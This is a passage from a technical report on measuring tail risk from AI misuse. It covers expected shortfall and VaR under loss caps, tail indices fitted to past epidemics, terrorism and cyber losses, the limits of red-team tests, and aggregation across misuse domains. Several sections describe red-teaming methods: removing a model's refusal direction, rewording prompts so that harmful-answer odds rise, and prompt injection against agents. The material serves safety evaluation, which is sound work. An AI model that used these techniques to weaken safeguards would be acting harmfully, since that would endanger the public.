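### What happens with a cap

No attack can kill more people than are alive or destroy more wealth than exists, and capping losses at such a limit makes ES finite for any tail index. However, Chen and Wang warn that imposing a bound can give varying or even misleading results. They accept that the financial world is finite but defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better.

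Suppose the analyst counts every loss above a cap M as a loss of M. ES at the 99% level is then VaR plus the average amount by which the worst 1% of capped losses exceed it. For an index of 1 and a cap above 100, this gives

ES = 100 × (1 + ln(M/100))

For an index of 0.5 and a cap above 10,000, it gives 200√M − 10,000. The table compares these with two indices above 1.

| Cap | Index 1.5 | Index 1.1 | Index 1 | Index 0.5 |
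|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63 | 326 | 561 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 64 | 473 | 1,021 | 190,000 |
| 100 million | 65 | 565 | 1,482 | 1,990,000 |
| 10 billion | 65 | 624 | 1,942 | 19,990,000 |
| No cap | 65 | 724 | infinite | infinite |

For an index of 1.5, the choice of cap hardly matters. For an index of 1, raising the cap a hundredfold always adds about 460 to ES. For an index of 0.5, the same increase raises ES about tenfold, so the result mostly reflects the cap. At that index, with a cap of 100 million, about half of ES comes from the 1-in-10,000 chance that the loss reaches the cap. In the column for 1.1, even a cap of 10 billion removes 14% of ES, so the cap can matter even when the mean is finite.

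ES also depends on how the cap is applied. Instead of counting losses above M as M, an analyst could exclude them and rescale the remaining probabilities. With an index of 0.5 and a cap of 100 million, this would reduce ES from 1.99 million to about 990,000. Counting the losses as M assumes that an outbreak whose modelled deaths exceed the population would kill everyone, while excluding them assumes that such an outbreak cannot happen.

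The cap on deaths is the world's population, which demographers know roughly. A developer can defend an ES that depends on this cap, but much of that ES may be the chance of killing nearly everyone multiplied by the population, and there are no past cases from which to estimate that chance. The cap on financial losses is more debatable. It could be a year's world output or the value of everything people own, but neither includes what a lasting collapse would cost later generations.

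### Tail indices from past epidemics, terrorism and cyber losses

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. They fitted a power-law tail to the 25 or so that killed more than about 200,000. They estimated the inverse of the tail index at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which puts the index at about 0.62. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7 for the index, so the data are compatible with a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this in a footnote but prefer to treat the mean as infinite before applying a cap.

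Their cap is the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. They stretch the scale of deaths so that the cap moves to infinity, fit the tail on the stretched scale, and convert back. The result, which they call the shadow mean, is 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the data. With their index, the shadow mean grows roughly as the cap to the power 0.38, so doubling the cap would raise it by about 30%. The Black Death, the deadliest epidemic in the data, killed about 137.5 million people, and stretching the scale changes even that figure by less than 1%. The data therefore provide almost no information about what happens near the cap.

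Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal tail fits as well as a power law. His estimate of the tail index rises with the threshold where the tail starts, from 0.34 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds. A log-normal distribution would produce this steady rise, while a true power law with an index below 1 generally would not. The usual estimator cannot show which distribution is right because it assumes a power law and always returns a positive index.

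The historical record is also incomplete. It contains only one epidemic between 750 and 1450 but eleven since 2008, and Corral lists ten missing Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by changing each death toll by up to 20% and by removing up to seven epidemics at random, and the index stayed below 1. But removing recorded epidemics at random does not correct for the small ones that nobody recorded.

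Corral shows how much the choice of distribution matters by asking how many total deaths to expect from an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 past epidemics of that size killed about 21 million people on average. The fitted log-normal gives an expected total of 109 million, and a power law with an index below 1 gives infinity. He presents this as a mathematical exercise rather than a forecast. Although he criticizes the power law, he stresses that a log-normal tail can still mean enormous risks.

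There is much more data on terrorism. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, they estimated an exponent of 2.4, plus or minus 0.1. This is the exponent of the probability density. The tail index, which describes how fast the chance of exceeding a given size falls, is one lower, at 1.4. The mean is finite, and ES at the 99% level is about 940 deaths for these attacks. ES would be about 650 with an index of 1.5 and about 1,500 with an index of 1.3.

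International attacks make up 12% of the database. Their exponent is 1.93, so their tail index is 0.93, which implies an infinite mean. As with epidemics, other distributions are plausible. Clauset and Woodard left out the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, and estimated the probability of at least one attack of that size over the whole period. They got 30% with a power law, 19% with a stretched exponential and 11% with a log-normal. When they also let the starting point of the tail vary, the power law gave 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that critics questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from one distribution.

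For cyber losses, Chen and Wang cite two studies by Eling and co-authors that put the index between 0.6 and 0.7, but give no margins of error. Such margins can be wide. In data on banks' operational losses, six of eight business lines had an index below 1, but only two were significantly below it. If the cyber estimates are right, the average damage per attack is infinite without a cap. Pooling the losses may not help, since *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) finds that sharing such losses can carry a penalty.

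### Whether these indices apply to AI misuse

Some effects of AI would leave the index unchanged. If a model doubles the number of attacks or the damage from each one, it multiplies the chance of exceeding any very high level of loss by a constant factor, so that chance still falls at the same rate as the level increases. A historical index is therefore reasonable if AI mostly brings more of the same kinds of attack. Even then, tripling the number of attacks multiplies a very high quantile of the yearly loss by about 2.2 if the index is 1.4, and by about 5.4 if it is 0.65.

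The historical tail index could be badly wrong if AI changes which kinds of attack people attempt. Clauset and Woodard report heavier tails for unconventional weapons than for guns, knives and explosives, although chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size. Suppose that 99% of attacks have an index of 1.4 and 1% have an index of 0.9, and that every attack kills at least ten people. Attacks that kill more than a given number of people are then more likely to be of the second kind only if that number is above about 98,000, far more than the deaths from any attack in the terrorism database. An analyst who fitted one index to past attacks would probably get a value close to 1.4, even though 0.9 determines the far tail.

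The historical record of epidemics may be relevant to engineered pathogens because contagion works the same way whatever the origin of the disease. Corral describes a simple model in which each infected person infects one other on average, which produces a power law with an index of 0.5. Real epidemics may come close to this condition if people respond to a growing outbreak by reducing contact until it stops growing. However, an attacker could choose a pathogen that spreads easily and release it in several cities, which might overwhelm the response. The possible death tolls might then cluster near the maximum instead of following a power law. Better medicine reduces death tolls, and medieval plagues are a poor guide to how a modern health service would cope.

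Perrier (2025) gives a theoretical argument for heavy tails in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. In his toy model, an AI system suddenly becomes dangerous when some parameter, such as its computing resources, crosses a critical value. He concludes that the damage has a Pareto-like tail. But the conclusion depends on his assumptions about the parameter and about how damage grows beyond the threshold, and the paper includes no data. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the distance past the threshold shrinks towards zero as the damage grows, but then uses a formula in which that distance increases. The model therefore gives little reason to prefer any particular tail index for misuse.

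The historical estimates of the tail index fall on both sides of 1, and extrapolating from past losses to AI misuse adds more uncertainty. So does uncertainty about the parameters, which can also make the tail heavier. A developer therefore cannot rule out that uncapped losses have an infinite mean. It should calculate its results with at least one index below 1 and one above, and check whether its decision changes.

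### What a developer can still report

Suppose that a release has a 2% chance each year of leading to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and that the death toll of such an attack follows a Pareto distribution. The figures are invented, but the two tail indices lie within the range of the historical estimates. Any death toll above the cap is counted as equal to the cap.

| Yearly figure | Index 0.7 | Index 1.4 |
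|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 100,000 deaths | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Chance of more than 10 million deaths | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| VaR at 99% | 2,700 | 1,600 |
| VaR at 99.9% | 72,000 | 8,500 |
| ES at 99%, cap of 8 billion | 780,000 | 5,700 |
| ES at 99%, cap of 80 million | 190,000 | 5,700 |

The exceedance probabilities in the first two rows are probably the most useful figures. They are always finite, do not depend on the cap as long as the level is below it, and can be understood without any theory. They still depend heavily on the index, but a reader can see which claim is in dispute. Someone who thinks the chance of more than 10 million deaths is closer to 1 in 32,000 than to 1 in 20 million can say so and give reasons.

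VaR is also finite, but at 99% it is similar for the two indices, even though one implies a far greater chance of mass death. VaR at 99.9% separates them more clearly. Chen and Wang also mention range value at risk, which averages VaR between two levels, such as 99% and 99.9%. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 and an index of 1, this average is about 256. It stays finite because it leaves out the worst 0.1% of outcomes, which is a serious drawback when those outcomes account for most of the harm.

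ES is still worth reporting if the developer states the cap, explains how it treats losses above the cap, and repeats the calculation with a much lower cap. If ES barely changes, as with an index of 1.4, the cap matters little. If ES falls from 780,000 to 190,000, readers should know that before they compare it with a limit. The developer can also report how much of ES comes from losses larger than any on record. With an index of 0.7 and a cap of 8 billion, attacks deadlier than the Black Death account for about 80% of ES.

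Comparing two releases can be easier than measuring the risk of either one. If one release has a lower chance of exceeding every level of loss, it is safer, even if both have an infinite mean. For example, classifiers that cut the chance of an attack from 2% to 0.2% make a release safer in this sense, although without a cap ES would be infinite both before and after. When neither release is better at every level, Chen and Wang suggest adding up the differences between the two releases' quantiles, a sum that can be finite even when both means are infinite. Both methods only rank the releases, so a developer can't use them to determine whether the safer one is safe enough.

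## Estimating the tail from a limited number of tests

Past epidemics and attacks provide some evidence of how much damage a successful attack does. A developer's own tests help estimate a different part of the loss, the chance that the model gives harmful help when asked. That chance may be so small that a few hundred or a few thousand test prompts produce no failures.

### What a clean result rules out

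Suppose a model answers 1,000 independent prompts and never gives a harmful answer. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. A model that fails 0.3% of the time would fail three million times in a billion prompts. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion prompts without a failure.

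Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change someone's beliefs about a model's failure rate. The main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a developer thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on all 520 prompts is strong evidence for the lower rate, because it reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result reduces the probability of the higher rate only to 44%, while a single failure would raise it to 61%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

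Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, argues that a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones helps more than a larger test. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt to break a model divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of safe models, a failed attempt cuts those odds by only a third. These rates are illustrative, and a developer would struggle to measure them for catastrophic misuse, since that would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

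All these calculations assume independent trials. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), each model answered each prompt three times. In 81.7% of prompt-model combinations, none of the three answers failed, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. Repeated prompts therefore provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce a failure and the rest never do. A test with 1,000 different prompts would almost certainly include at least one that fails, but a test with 100 prompts, each repeated ten times, would miss them all 37% of the time.

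### Forecasting the worst query

Recording a refusal as a simple pass loses information, because the model might have answered if the user had tried again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a given harmful output. Two refused queries may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. The researchers found that the highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set, so they could forecast it for sets much larger than the one they tested.

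In the invented example below, a developer measures the first two rows and extrapolates the others. The probabilities are powers of ten. Each time the number of queries rises tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4 and then to about −2.7.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
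| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow one of these types, the Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

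To check the forecasts, the researchers chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries. In most experiments, the harmful output was one fixed sentence, or a keyword in it, because researchers can compute its probability directly from the model without generating thousands of answers. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

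The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 queries to forecast, this rose to 86%. But the average error over all the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% refers to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method still did better than fitting a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The log-normal fit had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method.

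Many small probabilities can also add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues call this probability the aggregate risk and found that it can be high even when no single query works reliably.

The fitted line is uncertain because it rests on only ten points. If its slope in the invented example were wrong by a third in either direction, the worst of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability between about 1 in 210 and 1 in 23. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to carry over to such deployments, but nobody has tested it at that scale. They chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how models improve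 during training, and they suggest that later work check the fit of all three types of extreme value distribution.

The most doubtful assumption for misuse is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That may hold for ordinary customers, whose past queries resemble their future ones. But an attacker who gets a refusal changes the query, and one who finds a wording that works can share it. Jones and colleagues say they studied only attackers who do not adapt. The target outputs in their study also vary in how much they would help anyone. One of them, the name of the anthrax strain used by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, is public history.

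### Estimating the probability for one query

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that a model gives any harmful answer to a query, with a second model judging which answers are harmful.

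They first asked five small open-weight models the 313 harmful questions in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any tricks to get round refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each question, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

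Sampling ten thousand answers per question takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling. They drew answers from an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then corrected for the difference between the two models. Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. In 500 tries, the original model would probably give no harmful answers, while the unsafe version would give about 250. If each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, each counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. The estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, which is 1 in 10,000.

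Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by comparing the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, finding the direction that distinguishes them, and partly removing it. This weakens the model's tendency to refuse. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with very large weights dominate the estimate and make it erratic. So they blend the two models, or let the unsafe one write only the first words of each answer. They use a tenth of the questions to choose the best settings.

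With 1,000 samples per question, the method's estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison leaves out the questions with the rarest failures, those for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. For one question, the method puts the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm. The estimate would be too low if the original model had a way of giving harmful help that the unsafe version almost never used, and the samples might not reveal the problem.

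Small changes in wording had a very large effect. Another model, Grok-3, rewrote 309 of the questions 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. One question about spreading xenophobia had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, while one of its rewrites had a 19% chance. A developer who measured only the original question would have underestimated the rewrite's risk by a factor of about 200,000. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. However, they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every question probably had rewrites in both groups, which makes the test easier than predicting the worst case among new questions.

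*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting when rare failures will appear at scale from estimating the probability of one particular failure. A developer can combine the two by estimating elicitation probabilities with importance sampling and then extrapolating from the highest ones. Researchers have so far applied both methods mainly to single questions and answers, but planning an attack would probably take a long conversation.

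Importance sampling needs the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts produce an answer above some level of severity, a tenth of those produce one above a higher level, and a tenth of those reach the target, then the target's probability is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the worst prompts so far to find more like them. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often a model writes extremely long answers, a failure that wastes computing power but is not misuse. Their prompts are strings of words generated by a mathematical rule, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the failure occurs in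 real use.

### Expected shortfall from a small sample

These methods estimate a probability, but expected shortfall (ES) also depends on the sizes of the losses, which makes sampling error worse. With 1,000 equally likely samples, ES at the 99% level is the average of the ten largest losses.

Release B from the first section has a 9% chance of 100 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million, so its true ES at the 99% level is about 1,100. An analyst who simulates 1,000 years can't get an estimate close to that. There is a 99% chance that none of those years contains the million-death catastrophe, in which case the estimate is 100. Otherwise there is almost always just one catastrophe, and the estimate is about 100,000.

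Losses that vary continuously cause a milder version of the same problem. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, the true ES is 65. If each of the ten largest losses in a sample of 1,000 takes its median value, the largest is about 127 and the estimate is 46. But in about one sample in ten, the largest loss is above 464 and alone adds more than 46 to the estimate. ES estimates from heavy-tailed samples are therefore usually too low and occasionally far too high.

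The typical error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. When losses have a finite variance, halving the error takes four times as many samples. With a tail index of 1.5, the variance is infinite and halving the error takes eight times as many. With an index of 1.1, it takes about 2,000 times as many.

A developer can nearly eliminate sampling error in a simulation by running it for enough simulated years, such as 100 million. The result is then precise for the assumed distribution. If the assumed tail index is wrong, more simulation does not correct it, and evidence about the real tail accumulates only as fast as real attacks occur.

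### Sensitivity to a single loss

Statisticians call an estimate robust if a few unusual observations cannot change it much. *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures* (2022) uses a test of robustness that Cont, Deguest and Scandolo applied to risk measures in 2010. The test moves a small amount of probability to a loss of a chosen size and measures how much the estimate changes.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 samples and replaces one harmless outcome with a huge loss. The 99% VaR moves at most to the next larger loss in the sample, however large the new loss is. The 99% ES rises by about a tenth of the new loss. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) describes ES as non-robust because it is coherent. Leaving out the most extreme losses would make ES more robust, but *What is the best risk measure in practice?* reports that the resulting measure, "modified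 expected shortfall", is not coherent.

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that the classical definition of robustness, which classes a measure as either robust or not, does not suit risk measurement. They replace it with an index that shows the trade-off between each measure's robustness and its sensitivity to the tail. The index is better suited to misuse evaluations, where VaR can be stable because it leaves out the catastrophe, as it did in the earlier example when it was zero.

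Still, an extreme observation can be a mistake. If the largest loss in a sample comes from an expert's typing error or a judge model that misread an answer, the mistake carries over to ES almost in full. A developer can report ES with and without its largest observation, so that readers can at least see how much the estimate depends on it.

### Checking forecasts of ES

A developer who publishes a risk estimate should expect others to check it against events, which finance calls backtesting. Part of the debate about backtesting concerns elicitability, which is unrelated to the elicitation probabilities above. A risk measure is elicitable, as expectiles are, if some scoring rule gives an accurate forecaster the best expected score. Squared error is such a rule for the mean. For VaR at 99%, one such rule gives 99 penalty points for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 point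 for each unit by which it falls below. A forecaster minimises the expected penalty by choosing the level that the loss has a 1% chance of exceeding.

Gneiting proved in 2011 that no such rule exists for ES. To see why, suppose one release is certain to cause a loss of 50, and another has a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise causes none. Both have an ES of 50 at the 99% level. Suppose the developer then tosses a coin to choose between them. If a scoring rule for ES existed, an estimate of 50 would get the best expected score for each release, and therefore for the coin toss, because its expected score is the average of the two. But the worst 1% of outcomes for the coin toss consists of a 0.25% chance of losing 100 and a 0.75% chance of losing 50, so the correct ES is 62.5.

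Fissler and Ziegel got round this problem by finding scoring rules for VaR and ES as a pair. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) applies this result to backtesting. The counterexample no longer works, because the two releases have different VaRs, 50 and 0. Once VaR is known, ES is also the mean of something observable (VaR plus 100 times any excess of the loss over VaR), and means are easy to score. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that, in practice, only joint estimates can be compared. If a developer publishes ES without VaR, its forecast can't be scored against a critic's in this way.

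Comparing two forecasters by their average scores depends on elicitability, but checking one forecast on its own does not. Fissler and colleagues distinguish this comparison from the traditional backtest, which tests the null hypothesis that a forecast is correct. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests ES indirectly by counting how often losses exceed VaR at several levels. This works because the average of a few VaRs in the tail is close to ES.

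All these checks require observed losses. A bank with a 99% VaR for daily losses should see two or three losses above it in a year of trading, while a developer with a 99% VaR for yearly losses should see one in a century.

Until a catastrophe happens, scoring also favours whoever forecasts the least risk. The earlier domain has a 0.8% yearly chance of losing 100 units, with a VaR of 0 and an ES of 80. One forecaster reports both correctly, while another reports the correct VaR but an ES of 8. Because the VaRs are equal, a valid penalty is the squared difference between the forecast ES and 100 times the loss. In a year without a loss, the first forecaster's penalty is 6,400 points and the second's is 64. One catastrophe would outweigh more than a century of such results, but the chance of a decade without one is 92%, so the second forecaster would probably be well ahead after ten years.

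So a developer can't use a good record to show that its ES for catastrophic misuse is right. The developer can be scored on its forecasts of things that happen often, such as how many attempts its classifiers will block next month, or the highest elicitation probability in next month's traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking that probability during a deployment. This would also show whether the extrapolation still holds as users change.

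### CVaR as a target for language models

Several groups in 2026 used ES, usually calling it CVaR, to make language models safer. They measured loss as a score on a fixed scale, such as a toxicity rating from 0 to 1, rather than as harm in the world. Because such scores have a maximum, their mean is always finite. But an insult and a usable protocol for growing a pathogen might both get the maximum score, so a low ES on this scale does not imply a low ES measured in deaths.

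In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust a filter while a model is in use. A classifier rates each candidate answer, and the filter rejects those rated above a threshold. The threshold tends to fall after a bad round and rise after a good one. If the filter rejects every answer, the user gets nothing and the loss is zero. They aimed to keep the average toxicity in the worst 15% of rounds near 0.1. In tests with a small Llama model, it stayed close to that level even as the prompts became more dangerous. They used a second toxicity classifier in place of human raters.

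The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the prompts, which is unusual and valuable for misuse evaluations. But it requires bounded losses, and the method converges slowly in the far tail. With losses scaled from 0 to 1, the bound ensures that CVaR is within 0.1 of the target only after more than 20,000 rounds at the 85% level and more than 600 million at the 99% level. The method may perform much better than the bound, but it learns from its failures, so it is unsuitable when the first failure could be catastrophic.

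Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) change the model instead of filtering its answers in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Ordinary fine-tuning aims for a high average score, so many good answers can make up for a few terrible ones. Their method aims to raise the average score of the worst answers to each prompt, and the operator can choose after training what share of answers this covers, anywhere from 10% to 90%. On a toxicity test with a very small, 70-million-parameter model, the average toxicity of the worst fifth of answers fell from 0.46 to about 0.1, almost the same as for a model trained only for that share. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement and that a model can learn to exploit them.

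*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, whose spectral measure appeared earlier, applies the idea to agents. Before each step, the program samples several possible outcomes, scores their costs, and applies the measure to them. If the result exceeds what remains of the task's budget, the agent must try a different action, and after repeated failures it stops and gives a safe reply. Across four models, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks that inserted malicious instructions into the user's request from 77% to 45%. When the instructions were hidden in material the agent read, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. The agents remained about as good at their ordinary tasks. The recommended setting counts only costs above the 95% quantile, so with 20 sampled outcomes per step, each decision would depend on the two worst.

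## Combining several misuse domains

A developer with separate estimates for biological misuse and hacking still has to judge the release as a whole. The total loss is the sum of the losses in the two domains, but its distribution depends on whether large losses tend to occur in both domains in the same year, which can't be determined from the separate estimates. Suppose each domain has a 0.8% chance each year of causing a loss of 100 units, like the single domain in the comparison of risk measures. At the 99% level, each has a VaR of 0 and an ES of 80.

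### Three kinds of dependence

The two catastrophes might exclude each other, for example if only one group could carry out either attack and has the resources for just one. They might also be independent, or they might always coincide because the same failure leads to both. The table gives the risk of the total, with VaR and ES at the 99% level and θ = 0.05 for the entropic measure.

| The catastrophes | Chance of exactly one | Chance of both | VaR | ES | Entropic |
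|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude each other | 1.6% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |
| Are independent | 1.5872% | 0.0064% | 100 | 100.6 | 31.2 |
| Always coincide | 0 | 0.8% | 0 | 160 | 103.5 |
| *Sum of the separate numbers* | | | *0* | *160* | *31.2* |

The mean is 1.6 units in all three cases. If the catastrophes exclude each other, 1.6% of years contain a loss, which is more than 1%, so VaR is 100. If they always coincide, only 0.8% of years contain a loss and VaR falls to zero. By VaR, this is the safest of the three cases, although each loss is twice as large. VaR also violates subadditivity in the other two cases, because the separate VaRs add up to zero while the VaR of the total is 100.

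At the 99% level, ES ranks the cases in the order most people would expect. With independent catastrophes, the worst 1% of years includes the 0.0064% of years with a loss of 200, and the rest have a loss of 100, so the average is 100.64. At 95%, ES is 32 in all three cases, because every year with a loss falls within the worst 5% and ES is therefore 20 times the mean. At 99.9%, it is 100, 106.4 and 200. A developer who reports only the 95% level would see no effect of dependence.

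Misuse losses are zero in most years and enormous in a few, and VaR can fail to be subadditive for such losses even in a very simple example. *Subadditivity re–examined* finds that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. That may be right for a bank's trading portfolio, since VaR is subadditive when, for example, losses follow a joint normal distribution.

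### Why the sum is a safe upper limit

Under a coherent measure, the risk of the total loss never exceeds the sum of the domains' separate risks, however the losses depend on each other. This follows from subadditivity, and the dual representation shows why. Under any one of the measure's probability models, the expected total loss is the expected biological loss plus the expected cyber loss. Neither expected loss can exceed that domain's own risk, which is the largest expected loss over the same set of models.

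An even simpler argument works for ES, and it is one of several in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts and Wang, 2015). Suppose an analyst has simulated 1,000 equally likely years. The 99% ES of the total loss is the average total loss in the ten worst years. The biological losses in those years cannot add up to more than the biological losses in the ten years with the highest biological losses, and the same is true of cyber losses. So the ES of the total is at most the sum of the separate ES values for biological and cyber losses.

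The two sides are equal if the same ten years are the worst for both domains. This always happens when the losses are comonotonic, meaning that one never falls when the other rises. In the example, the limit is 80 + 80 = 160, which the total reaches when the catastrophes coincide.

A developer with separate safety teams can therefore add up their ES values without knowing how the domains are related, as long as the teams use the same unit, period and level, and the same probabilities for any event that affects more than one domain.

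The limit becomes loose as the number of domains grows. With seven independent domains like these, the ES of the total is about 113, while the separate values sum to 560. A developer with evidence that the domains are independent should report both figures, because the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on that evidence.

A convex measure that is not coherent gives no such guarantee. The entropic value of each domain is 15.6, so the separate values add up to 31.2, but the entropic value of the total loss is 103.5 when the catastrophes coincide. It is this high because the exponential weight on a loss of 200 is about 22,000, the square of the weight on a loss of 100. For independent losses, the entropic value of the total is exactly the sum of the separate values, so a developer who adds them in effect assumes independence.

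Convexity gives a different upper limit. The total L₁ + L₂ is the average of 2L₁ and 2L₂, so its risk is at most the average of the risks of those doubled losses. In the example, the risk of the doubled loss is 103.5 for each domain, so the limit is also 103.5. Each team would have to report the risk of twice its loss, or of seven times its loss if there were seven domains. This is easy to calculate, but the reported number would change whenever the company added a domain.

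### When nobody knows the dependence

Dependence uncertainty means that the distribution of each loss is known but how the losses depend on each other is not. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) summarises the known limits on the VaR of a total and gives an algorithm for calculating them for large portfolios. These limits are the lowest and highest VaR that any form of dependence could produce.

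In the two-domain example, ES and VaR at 99% vary only with the chance that both catastrophes happen in the same year. ES is 100 when that chance is zero, rises by 10 for every 0.1 percentage points until it reaches 160 at 0.6%, and stays there. VaR is 100 up to 0.6% and zero above it. A developer with no information about the overlap can therefore report an ES of 160 and know it is not too low. Perfect dependence also gives the highest ES, but it gives a VaR of zero, the lowest possible value.

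When the size of the losses varies, perfect dependence may not give the highest VaR for the total. Two Pareto losses with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 2 each have a VaR of 10 and an ES of 20 at the 99% level. If they are perfectly dependent (comonotonic), their VaRs add, so the total has a VaR of 20. But if the worst 1% of outcomes falls in the same states for both losses, and within those states the largest values of one occur with the smallest values of the other, the total is at least 28.3 in every one of those states, and so is its VaR. The ES of the total cannot exceed 40 under any dependence.

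VaR for the combined losses can exceed the sum of the separate values only when the correlation is below its maximum. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) notes that this often confuses practitioners, who expect the highest correlation to give the highest risk. It also shows that the range of possible combined VaRs narrows with partial information, such as knowing that all the losses are positively correlated.

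All of this assumes that each domain's own distribution is correct, which it may not be. According to a former HBOS employee quoted by Embrechts and colleagues, an outside adviser to the British bank estimated that a particular event would happen once in 100,000 years. The bank thought this was too optimistic and submitted an estimate of once in 10,000 years, but the event happened a year and a half later.

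### One safeguard in every domain

A developer usually knows something about how the domains depend on each other, because it built some of the causes of that dependence. Suppose the same classifier protects both domains and has a 4% chance each year of failing badly, for instance because attackers find a general way round it. If it fails, each domain has a 20% chance of a catastrophe, independently of the other. If it holds, neither domain has a catastrophe. Each domain's annual chance of catastrophe is still 0.8%, so the separate estimates are unchanged.

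| | Independent classifiers | Shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 1.59% | 1.44% |
| Chance of both | 0.0064% | 0.16% |
| ES at 99% | 100.6 | 116 |
| ES at 99.9% | 106.4 | 200 |

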